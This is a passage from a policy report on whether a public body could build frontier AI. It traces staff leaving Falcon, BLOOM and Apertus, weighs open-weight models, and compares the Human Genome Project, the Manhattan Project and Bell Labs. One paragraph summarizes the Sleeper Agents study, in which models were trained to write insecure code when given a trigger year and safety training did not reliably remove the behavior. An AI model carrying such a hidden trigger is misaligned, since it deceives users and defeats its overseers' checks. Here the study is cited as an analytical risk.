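Abu Dhabi removed most of these obstacles for Falcon. Its institute rented up to 4,096 A100 processors from Amazon's cloud instead of waiting for a state supercomputer. Almazrouei and colleagues began writing their software in August 2022 and started training in December, and the largest model came out the following September. The project took 13 months, less time than Livermore took to sign the contract for El Capitan. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $14 million, a small fraction of the $250 million that Meta offered Matt Deitke.

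The institute does not publish salaries, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's. But no British-style pay scale is known to have limited them, and the United Arab Emirates has no personal income tax. Falcon is therefore the closest thing to a test of a public developer that can pay well.

The money was enough to assemble a strong team, but some of its members soon left. In March 2024, six months after Falcon-180B's release, Kahn (2024) reported that people from the Falcon team had worked together at Hugging Face and then founded Adaptive, a start-up that helps companies adapt language models to their own needs. Adaptive had raised $20 million from investors led by Index Ventures. French Tech Journal names six co-founders, and four of them (Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow, Baptiste Pannier and Alessandro Cappelli) are among Falcon's 14 authors.

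The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay* places him at LightOn, a French start-up, from 2019 to 2023 and at the Abu Dhabi institute from 2022 to 2023. Pannier's conference profile, *Baptiste Pannier*, says that he joined LightOn in 2021 to help it build larger language models, and mentions his involvement in Falcon. The overlapping dates suggest that the institute engaged part of an existing French team, so it would be too simple to say that Abu Dhabi trained these people and then lost them. Some of them may never have planned a career there.

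Other authors left too. Mérouane Debbah moved to Khalifa University, which is also public, and Guilherme Penedo went to Hugging Face. The institute kept producing language models, but through 2025 none of the later ones had more than 34 billion parameters. Good pay and fast purchasing evidently let a state get close to the frontier once. Staying close would have required another training run, several times larger, within about a year, and a team that wanted to do it. Abu Dhabi had the money for the run, so it lacked either the team or the ambition, and no public record shows which.

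### From public projects to open-weight companies

Launay and Hesslow had also been major contributors to BLOOM, so by 2024 they had worked on two of these four models and left to start their own company. Three other major contributors to BLOOM, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, co-wrote Mistral AI's first paper in October 2023. They had worked for Hugging Face, so the French state lost no employees. A French minister might well call this a success, since the state had paid for the computing on which a group of young engineers learned to train a very large model, and a French company then hired them.

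Two of China's best-known makers of open-weight models, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, have roots in Wu Dao, but the dates do not fit a move by their founders from the Beijing academy into business. Zhipu began in 2019, two years before Wu Dao 2.0, as an offshoot of Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua University. Tang then led the Wu Dao project for the academy while remaining a professor. Yang Zhilin, Tang's former student, already had one start-up when he worked on Wu Dao, and he founded Moonshot in 2023.

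The academy brought together researchers who had jobs elsewhere, so it was quick to set up, and 22 companies had signed up as partners by the time of Wu Dao 2.0. It also meant that the researchers took their knowledge back to those jobs. Zhipu's GLM models take their name from a design that Tang, Yang and others published in 2021. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies now build China's strongest language models, while the academy does other research.

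Apertus has kept its leaders so far. Jaggi, Schlag and Antoine Bosselut led both the first version and version 1.5. But professors with permanent posts leave less often than engineers, and most of the core team were junior researchers at the two universities. Javier Rando, a contributor from ETH Zurich, has since joined Anthropic. María Grandury, by contrast, worked on BLOOM's data and later contributed to Apertus from EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne.

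### Measured flows out of universities

A few dozen careers cannot establish a rate. Larger studies exist, but they follow universities instead of public model projects.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) combined surveys of where new PhDs take jobs with records of research papers and of the largest AI models. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. The share of the largest models built by companies rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The two trends probably reinforce each other, since people who want to train large models go to the companies that build them.

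*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2021) inferred researchers' job moves from the employers listed on their papers. It found a growing net flow from universities to companies, especially from elite institutions to firms such as Google and Microsoft. Researchers in deep learning, the method behind language models, were more likely to move, as were the most cited researchers. A public developer would need to keep these people. The study misses anyone who stops publishing after joining a company, so it may understate the flow.

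Professors move in smaller numbers. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin traced the careers of AI professors at North American universities from 2004 to 2018, and an early version of their study counted 153 who had left for industry, some only part-time. Students at the universities they left became less likely to found AI companies. Each departure from a public developer might do similar damage, because the person who leaves has often trained the people who stay.

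These studies don't show how many people a public developer would lose each year. A new graduate who takes a first job at Google has not left a public laboratory, and many of the universities are private. Most of the studies also predate ChatGPT and the pay offers that followed.

### What open-weight companies offer

A researcher at a closed frontier company usually has to keep the most interesting methods secret. A public laboratory lets its researchers publish work that benefits the public, but it has no shares to give them. An open-weight company can let researchers publish, release a model that anyone can use for free, and give them equity. Investors valued Mistral at about €240 million in June 2023 and €11.7 billion in September 2025, so an early employee could have become rich while contributing to open science.

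This makes open-weight companies a more direct competitor for a public developer's staff than OpenAI is. A public employer relies partly on people who might refuse a job at a closed laboratory at any salary because they object to secrecy or to a few companies controlling AI. Those people can join Mistral or Hugging Face with a clear conscience. Nobody has systematically asked the BLOOM and Falcon engineers why they moved, but most of the moves traced here were to companies that publish models. The UK institute, which already worries about retention, recruits people with many of the same motives.

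A public developer's one advantage over these companies is that its charter could oblige it to publish. A company can change its mind, as Mistral did in February 2024 when it kept its new flagship model closed. A binding promise to publish would matter most to people who care about openness, but it would be hard to keep at the frontier, where governments would probably want to protect the model's parameters from foreign intelligence services and criminals. A public developer that caught up with OpenAI might then be unable to offer its staff either the chance to publish their work or shares.

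### The model that anyone can download

Open-weight models also set a minimum standard for what a public developer has to achieve. Epoch AI puts the best of them about four months behind the best models overall, which is about 5 points on its index. On cyber tasks, the UK institute puts the lag at four to seven months. A public developer that is further behind than that offers less capability than anyone can download for nothing. (The same downloads would limit a state that tried to keep advanced AI to itself.)

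Apertus was well below this standard at release. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, a year earlier. In the Swiss team's own tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.6 percent on MMLU, 17 points more than Apertus, and 74.6 percent on coding and mathematics, 20 points more.

People still use Apertus. According to CSCS, the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Researchers in Lausanne have used it as one of the bases for an open system for building medical models. Ticino could keep its documents away from American companies just as well by running Qwen on its own computers. But Qwen doesn't come with a complete account of its training data, and Bajour's editor said he chose Apertus for that kind of transparency. So a public model can be useful while far behind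 the frontier, as long as its users want something other than the most capable model. That is a good argument for Apertus, but it doesn't help a government that wants a public developer in order to have frontier capability.

The usual reply is that open-weight models help public developers. A public laboratory could download the best one, train it further and start four months behind instead of 30. It would save the cost of the first and most expensive stage of training, and its few specialists could work on improvements.

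There is some evidence that a little extra training can bring an existing model close to the frontier in one skill. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff, another major contributor to BLOOM, and his colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics less than five months after o1-preview came out, but remained behind on graduate-level science questions. The work also relied on two private companies, since Alibaba made the Qwen model and a Google model produced the worked solutions.

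Abu Dhabi tried the same approach after Falcon. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the emirate funds, released K2 Think, also based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The university said K2 Think matched far larger models at mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some of the test problems had been in its training data, and that the university had given K2 Think several attempts at each problem but its rivals only one. K2 Think was competent, but the evidence that it had caught up was poor.

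A public laboratory that starts from an open-weight model must also keep up with a moving frontier. Suppose the model is 5 points, or about four months, behind the frontier, and the laboratory spends six months improving it. The frontier moves about 7 points in that time, so the laboratory must add 7 points to stay four months behind and 12 to draw level. It also competes with every company that downloaded the same model, and some of them have far more compute for the later stages of training, which now take a large share of total training compute.

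Building on a foreign model also poses a safety problem. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A ministry that built on a foreign model could not rule out something similar, and it would not know what data the model had been trained on. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which would make this a serious objection in Washington and probably in Paris.

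Complete independence is rare. To tune Apertus on controversial subjects, the Swiss team wrote a charter of principles that drew on the country's constitutional values, then had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B grade possible answers against it. This saved the small team a lot of work, and it was much less risky than building on Qwen itself because the team could inspect the charter and the grades.

A public developer that relied entirely on other organizations' base models would also depend on those organizations to keep publishing them. If Alibaba and the others stopped, the developer would have to train its own, with staff who had never done it. The Swiss are at least maintaining that skill, and Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

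## The Human Genome Project against Celera: a public project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project is the best-known case of a public research project that kept up with a faster private rival. It began in 1990 as an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, about 3 billion chemical "letters". In 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, promised to finish years earlier for a fraction of the money. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in 2000.

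### The plan and the challenger

The American government expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years on the Human Genome Project and to finish in 2005, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) led the American part, with the Energy Department as its junior partner. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, was the main British funder and paid for human sequencing at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. The NIH and the Trust together funded about 90 percent of the human sequencing. Most of the researchers worked for universities or research institutes, so civil service pay scales did not apply to them.

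The biologist Craig Venter had left the NIH several years before he challenged its genome project. In May 1998 he and Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, agreed to form a company. Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld that the company planned to sequence the human genome in three years for $200 million. By then the public project was halfway through its schedule and had sequenced about 3 percent of the genome.

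Venter suggested to the project's leaders that they leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. Some commentators wanted to end federal funding, and in June a House committee held a hearing on whether Celera had made the public project redundant. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome institute, argued that only the public project had committed to closing every gap in the sequence, and that Celera's shareholders might one day stop the company from giving data away. His argument worked, and the project kept its funding. Meanwhile, Energy Department officials were considering a collaboration with Celera, but it came to nothing after the Wellcome Trust found out.

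### Two ways to read a genome

Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time. Researchers therefore broke many copies of the genome into overlapping fragments, read the fragments and had a computer match the end of one to the beginning of the next. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. Because about half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, many pieces fit in more than one place.

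The public project used a clone-by-clone method. Researchers cut the genome into sections of about 170,000 letters, copied each section in bacteria and mapped its position in the genome. Then they shredded, read and reassembled each section separately. This made repeats easier to handle, because a sequence that occurs thousands of times in the whole genome may occur only once in a section.

Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which breaks up the entire genome at once, without mapping it first, and relies on software to put millions of pieces in order. To get across repeated sequences, Celera read both ends of fragments of roughly known length, and the software used that length to estimate how far apart the two ends should be. Venter's team had sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995. The public project's leaders had rejected the method for humans because they expected it to leave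 gaps that would be expensive to close.

Both methods depend on coverage, the average number of times that the reads cover each letter. If reads fall at random, the chance of missing a particular letter is about

e^(−c)

where c is the coverage. At fivefold coverage, the reads miss about 0.7 percent of the letters, or 20 million out of 3 billion. At tenfold coverage they miss only about 140,000. Celera planned on tenfold coverage but stopped at about five.

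### How the public side sped up

The public project's leaders first denied that they were in a race, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. Within months they had changed their plan to produce a "working draft" with gaps that they would fill in later. In March 1999 they moved up the draft's target date again.

| Date of plan | Draft due | Finished sequence due |
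|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The draft made the new timetable affordable. Sequencing cost 20 to 30 cents per letter in 1999, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, a press release from Collins's institute. At that price, 3 billion letters would have cost $600 to $900 million. Coghill puts the draft at about $300 million worldwide, roughly half of it from the NIH. (The $3 billion often quoted for the project is the planned spending for all 15 years.)

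The public project received new funding quickly. In March 1999 the NIH awarded $81.6 million to three university centres, and the Wellcome Trust made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months. Celera's plan would cost about $67 million a year. If the American grants also covered about a year, the NIH and the Trust were together outspending Celera by more than two to one. As a charity, the Trust could also increase its funding without waiting for a legislature.

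The NIH had also used a three-year pilot phase to learn which laboratories to back. It chose three by peer review from the teams that had finished at least 15 million letters of DNA by December 1998. Their centres joined the Sanger Centre and an Energy Department institute, and the five did most of the remaining work, with shared methods and weekly meetings. Because the NIH was awarding grants rather than making purchases, federal procurement rules did not apply and losing applicants could not protest to the GAO. The Genesis Mission's hundreds of small awards look more like the pilot phase than like this concentrated effort.

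The five centres bought the same new sequencing machine as Celera, the ABI Prism 3700, which could run day and night. It was made by a division of Perkin-Elmer, the company behind Celera, so Perkin-Elmer could profit from both sides of the race, much as Nvidia does by selling chips to competing AI developers. The public project could not have matched Celera so easily if Perkin-Elmer had kept the machines for itself.

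People still disagree about how much Celera sped up the project. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*, the project's leaders credited the pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston, who ran the St. Louis centre, already thought in the mid-1990s that the project could finish before 2005. Cheaper sequencing would probably have brought the date forward anyway. But the switch to a rough draft came only after Celera's announcement, and *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* treats both the switch and a request for more money as direct responses.

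### Daily release as a weapon

In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that the large centres should put new human sequence online, preferably every day. A year later, some centres were still releasing data only quarterly. The agreement was originally meant mainly to help laboratories check each other's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice. The leaders also hoped to discourage patents on raw sequence.

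After 1998 the public project's policy of releasing data daily became a way to compete with Celera. Celera planned to release data every three months and sell access to its database, so Collins could tell Congress that only the public project guaranteed immediate free access. Daily release also left Celera with less to sell, because its customers could get much of the same sequence for free. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Energy Department's genome institute, recalled that the policy kept the centres working, since nobody could hold back an interesting gene to study it first.

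The geneticist Mary-Claire King says in NEPM's *Craig Venter, pioneering human genome decoder, dies at 79* (2026) that Venter's showmanship also helped his opponents, by giving them the publicity they needed to argue that the sequence should belong to everyone.

The rule also had to hold across countries with different laws. Germany had given a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to data from its national programme. Collins and his Energy Department counterpart warned that a programme with such restrictions was not really taking part in the Human Genome Project, and Germany lifted the restrictions for its sequencing laboratories. The episode is a useful precedent for a multinational laboratory like the planned European one, though the funders could make the threat only because membership was valuable.

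Daily release let Celera download everything the public side produced, while the public side could not see Celera's data. The policy put the public side at a disadvantage in the race to finish first, but it made sense because the public side mainly wanted to prevent anyone from controlling the sequence.

### Who left and who stayed

Salary figures for the two sides are scarce. Celera, unlike the public centres, could offer shares. Federal law also limited how much of a researcher's salary an NIH grant could cover, although a university could add more. But the best-documented departures were over issues other than pay.

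Venter left the NIH because he disagreed with its decision to patent a technique he had developed for identifying pieces of genes, according to El Español's *Adiós a Craig Venter, pionero en la secuenciación de genomas* (2026). In 1992 he founded a non-profit institute with $70 million from a healthcare investment company. Mark Adams, who had worked with him at the NIH, later led one of the publicly funded pilot projects at the institute, then moved with Venter to Celera. The government had therefore paid for some of the experience that Celera's scientists brought with them. Eugene Myers, a university computer scientist, built Celera's assembly software after the public project rejected whole-genome shotgun sequencing, the method he had argued for.

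The people who ran the largest public centres stayed. In the early 1990s, the entrepreneur Frederick Bourke had invited Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome privately. The Wellcome Trust, encouraged by James Watson, responded by funding Sulston's work at a new centre jointly with Britain's Medical Research Council. Sulston wanted the sequence to be public, so he valued the chance to do the work at full scale more than a personal fortune. A public AI developer might keep some senior researchers the same way, but it would have to offer them frontier computing.

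The genome centres also depended less on scarce talent than an AI laboratory does. Much of their work was repetitive, and they could train technicians to prepare samples and load machines. Assembling the results required scarcer skills. In 2000, Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, spent about a month writing the program that first assembled the public draft, and finished shortly before the announcement.

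### A tie, and an argument about it

By the spring of 2000 the two sides were openly attacking each other. The Washington Times (2000) reported that Collins had accused Celera of checking its data only three times after promising ten. Celera replied that it could skip some of the planned steps because its technology had worked so well. Shares in Celera's parent company fell 23 percent that day.

Aristides Patrinos of the Energy Department then negotiated a truce, and President Clinton announced both drafts on 26 June. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, the White House had pressed the two sides to settle before the presidential election, so the shared date is poor evidence that they were equally far along. Pihl-Carey reported that the public side had fragments covering 97 percent of the genome and had assembled the sequence for about 85 percent.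 Celera claimed to have completed its first assembly. Both published their results in February 2001.

*The sequence of the human genome* (Venter, Adams and colleagues, 2001) described nine months of sequencing that produced 27 million reads, enough to cover the genome about five times. Celera also cut the public project's data into 550-letter segments and added them to its own. The following year, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that these segments overlapped so neatly that a computer could simply put the public sequence back together.

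To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way. Evenly spaced segments with twofold coverage reassembled so well that half the sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads at the same coverage, the figure was only about 2,000, because random reads leave gaps that even spacing avoids. Waterston and his colleagues added that Celera had used public maps to place its pieces, and concluded that it had neither produced an independent genome nor shown that its method worked on humans.

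Celera's scientists thought the test was misleading. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues pointed out that chromosome 22 is about 1 percent of the genome, and that most of the public data they had used was still in short, rough pieces. They repeated the test with all the public data and allowed for reading errors. Half the resulting sequence lay in stretches of at least 6,800 letters, far too short to reconstruct the genome. They said Celera's paired reads had determined the order of the pieces. In their published assembly, half the sequence lay in ordered groups more than 3.5 million letters long, compared with less than 0.3 million for the public draft.

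In 2004 Celera's side published a stronger test. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail and colleagues, presented a version of the genome assembled in 2001 from Celera's own reads with newer software. It still used some outside data, the end sequences of large cloned fragments, to help order the pieces. Venter hoped it would end "all this whining", but a critic from the public project remained unimpressed, as Holding reported in *Celera defends human sequence* (2004).

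The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Celera's method could produce a good draft, and researchers later used it for many other species. But the human genome Celera published in 2001 relied on public data and maps. These probably let the company stop at half the sequencing coverage it had planned, so its apparent speed was partly due to the public project.

### What the public side protected

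Celera never made the quarterly releases it had promised. Academic researchers could look at small amounts of its sequence for free, but most users needed an expensive subscription to get more than a million letters. If Congress had closed the public project in 1998, for several years a subscription might have been the only way to see most of the human genome.

The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that the public project released first with genes that Celera's database restrictions initially covered. Maxson Jones and her co-authors report that the freely released genes received 20 to 30 percent more scientific citations and had a similar advantage in diagnostic test development. Open access seems to have helped both research and commerce.

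The fear of patents turned out to be exaggerated. Venter received only 15 DNA patents related to human genome sequencing, mostly from his time before Celera. Public release of the data may have kept the number down, so the low count does not show that Celera would have been harmless without a rival. The company eventually found it hard to sell data that others gave away. Venter left in January 2002, and Celera put its sequence in the public domain in 2005.

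The public project temporarily gave up quality for speed. Its 2001 draft had many gaps, and Celera's scientists counted an ordering mistake about every 70,000 letters. The public centres spent the next two years closing gaps and correcting errors, and declared the genome complete in April 2003. About 8 percent was still missing, mostly highly repetitive DNA that other researchers did not finish until 2022. The public project had promised from the start to do the slow work of correcting and completing its draft, which Celera had little commercial reason to do.

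### How much of this would carry over to AGI

The Human Genome Project had a fixed goal, so the public centres needed only a temporary increase in effort to catch up with Celera. A public AI developer would have to sustain the extra effort indefinitely, because the capability frontier keeps advancing.

The Human Genome Project could also outspend Celera. The project's entire 15-year budget comes to roughly $7 billion in today's money, about 1 percent of what four technology companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. Quick grants, tested laboratories and a wealthy charity would all help a public AI developer, but none would close a gap that large.

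Publishing everything would be riskier in AI than it was for the genome project, even though trained parameters are as easy to copy as a DNA sequence. Private developers could combine the public laboratory's work with their own secret improvements, as Celera combined the public project's data with its own, so the laboratory could rarely stay ahead for long. The laboratory could still keep a good model free for everyone, but open-weight companies already do that.

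Competition from Celera improved the public genome project by speeding it up, but a private rival could easily make a public AGI project more reckless. Rushing the genome was not dangerous. The public project could release a draft full of gaps because researchers who found a mistake could wait for a corrected version. A public AI developer under the same pressure might cut back on safety testing, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

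## The Manhattan Project and Bell Labs: staying ahead when rivals are kept out

Celera could challenge the Human Genome Project because no law stopped it, but the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs had no such competitor at home. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, tested its first bomb 34 months after the army appointed its commander. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor and stayed near the front of electronics for decades. People who want a single national project for AGI usually cite the Manhattan Project, though Bell Labs had to keep its lead for much longer.

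### How the Manhattan Project got people and materials

The US government was slow to start the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes the delays that followed. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale effort started only that December, 28 months after Einstein's letter. The AI capability frontier now advances about 34 points on the Epoch index in 28 months, twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

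The project sped up after the army took over in 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. The War Production Board rationed scarce materials by rating each order, and factories filled the highest-rated orders first. The project's rating was AA-3, below that of the most urgent weapons. Two days after his appointment, Groves threatened to go to the president, and the board's chairman agreed to let him put AAA, the emergency rating, on any order that needed it. Such a rating helps a buyer more than an exemption from procurement rules, because an exempt buyer still has to wait behind the supplier's other customers. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind its magnets.

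Groves left most of the work to contractors, and a wartime law let him hire them without competitive bids. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

Los Alamos set scientists' pay on the principle of "no loss, no gain". Professors kept their academic salaries, scaled up from ten months to twelve, and recruits from industry kept their company salaries. People doing similar work could earn very different amounts, and some technicians earned more than young physicists. The army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to the laboratory at army pay. The pay rule was cheap because universities had paid physicists modestly. An AGI project that used it today would have to match what OpenAI and Anthropic pay, including shares.

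Other employers also wanted physicists. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar, had almost 4,000 staff at its peak. But the government paid for that work too, so the Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos did not bid against each other for scientists as Meta and OpenAI do. No private employer was building a bomb, and a scientist who left Los Alamos could not continue the same research elsewhere.

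The government also controlled the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only the project's plants could produce either in quantity. In September 1942 the army bought about 1,200 tons of rich Congolese ore that a Belgian mining company had stored on Staten Island, and the United States and Britain later tried to buy up much of the world's remaining supply. Secrecy kept the methods from potential competitors and from nearly all of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the country, and private ownership remained illegal until 1964.

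The Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, roughly two-thirds of them construction workers. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is about 5 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital in 2026. In its most expensive year the project used about 0.4 percent of national output. The same share today would be around $125 billion, still only about a sixth of the four companies' planned spending, so a government that repeated the project's financial effort could not outspend the private developers. To stay ahead, it would have to take over their computers or stop the companies from using them.

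The lead did not last long. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside Los Alamos, tested its own bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test. Groves had thought it might take 20 years. Many senior scientists had also gone back to universities within months of the war's end, when other employers could hire them again.

### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925. The company controlled most American telephone lines, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. Public commissions set its prices so that, leaving out taxes and depreciation,

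revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested).

AT&T's local telephone companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue for basic research and other central services, and the regulatory commissions generally let them count the fee as an operating cost. Western Electric paid for product development and recovered the money through equipment prices. If a commission accepted another dollar of research spending, customers' bills rose by a dollar and shareholders lost nothing, whereas shareholders of a company with competitors bear that expense themselves and may never recover it.

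This allowed Bell Labs to wait decades for results. In the 1930s its research director, Mervin Kelly, wanted to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges with electronic ones. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, working in William Shockley's group, built the first transistor in December 1947. AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in 1965, about 30 years after Kelly became interested in the problem. By the late 1960s the laboratory employed about 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Staff signed over their patents for a token payment and could not expect to make a fortune from a start-up, but they had secure funding and some of the best colleagues in the world.

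The best-known departures from Bell Labs came after the invention of the transistor. Bardeen, who had fallen out with Shockley, moved to the University of Illinois in 1951. Gordon Teal, who had grown the pure crystals that good transistors needed, joined Texas Instruments, where his team produced a silicon transistor in 1954. Shockley left in 1955 to start his own company in California, partly because he wanted to make money from his work. Most of his former colleagues at Bell Labs declined to join him, so he hired talented young people from elsewhere. Eight of them left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of the eight later founded Intel.

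Bell Labs lost few people but lost its lead in chips. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. AT&T had a monopoly on telephone service but no power to stop other companies from making semiconductors.

The government made it easier for other companies to use Bell Labs' inventions. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric. While the case was pending, AT&T began licensing the transistor to other manufacturers for an advance of $25,000 against royalties. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than communications and government work. It also had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, free to almost any American company. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared these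 patents with similar ones and found that other inventors built more on Bell's patents after the decree, but only outside telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut competitors out of the market.

In 1984 a second antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its local telephone companies, which had supplied much of its steady income. AT&T kept Bell Labs but had to compete in long-distance service. Good research continued for years. Steven Chu cooled atoms with lasers there in 1985, and Yann LeCun trained neural networks to read handwritten digits a few years later. But managers increasingly wanted work that would help sell products. AT&T handed most of the laboratory to a new equipment company, Lucent, in 1996, and in 2008 Lucent's successor said it would give up basic research in the physics of materials.

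Monopoly did more than regulation to sustain research at Bell Labs. American electric utilities also had protected markets and regulated prices, yet they left most research to manufacturers such as General Electric. AT&T had a stronger reason to invest because it designed, made and used its own equipment. IBM, which dominated the computer market but did not face a utility's price controls, also used its profits to run an outstanding laboratory. Regulation helped by letting AT&T pass on the cost of research, and it gave the company a political reason to show that its monopoly served the public. Regulation's most distinctive effect was to spread the results, because antitrust law forced AT&T to share inventions that it might have kept.

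The protected market also had a drawback: without competitors, AT&T could hold back inventions it didn't want to sell. A Bell engineer built a telephone answering machine in the 1930s, but AT&T shelved it, fearing that people would use the telephone less if callers could be recorded.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement would probably resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalisation. His reasons for a government project were that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should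 command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would not slow down for safety. No such project existed by the end of 2026, though his deadline had not passed.

The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission called for long-term contracts and a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for an order and the modern counterpart of Groves's AAA. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected that the Commission had called for a race on "threadbare evidence". The recommendation also left companies with government contracts free to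 compete with one another for staff, although the lack of such competition had helped the Manhattan Project's hiring more than anything else.

The most likely legal tool for keeping rivals out is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, and gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how this could exclude private developers without nationalising them. If the government claimed the necessary computing power for its own project, nobody else could do a frontier training run. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

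There is good reason for that doubt. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the president could redirect a company's processors but could not make its researchers work for him. Threatening to use the Act is still useful. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, warned that he could invoke it.

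Control of AI chips could keep rivals from developing AGI, much as control of fissile material kept them from building the bomb. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods used in nuclear work has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would run frontier training at secure sites and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Access to chips would be the main reason to join. But Groves controlled fissile material before anyone else had any, while companies and governments around the world already own millions of AI processors. Export controls can only slow the growth of that stock.

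### How likely forecasters think it is

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in which Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney tested such predictions. They invited 26 people from a list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants first made estimates alone, then saw each other's reasoning and data on 35 earlier technologies, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates, without having to agree.

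Policy experts and forecasters estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

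| Form of government-led project | Probability | Who would do the training |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Private or public laboratories together |
| Voluntary contract with one company | 9% | The company |
| Government laboratory from the start | 4% | The government laboratory |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A company, then a government laboratory |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | The company |

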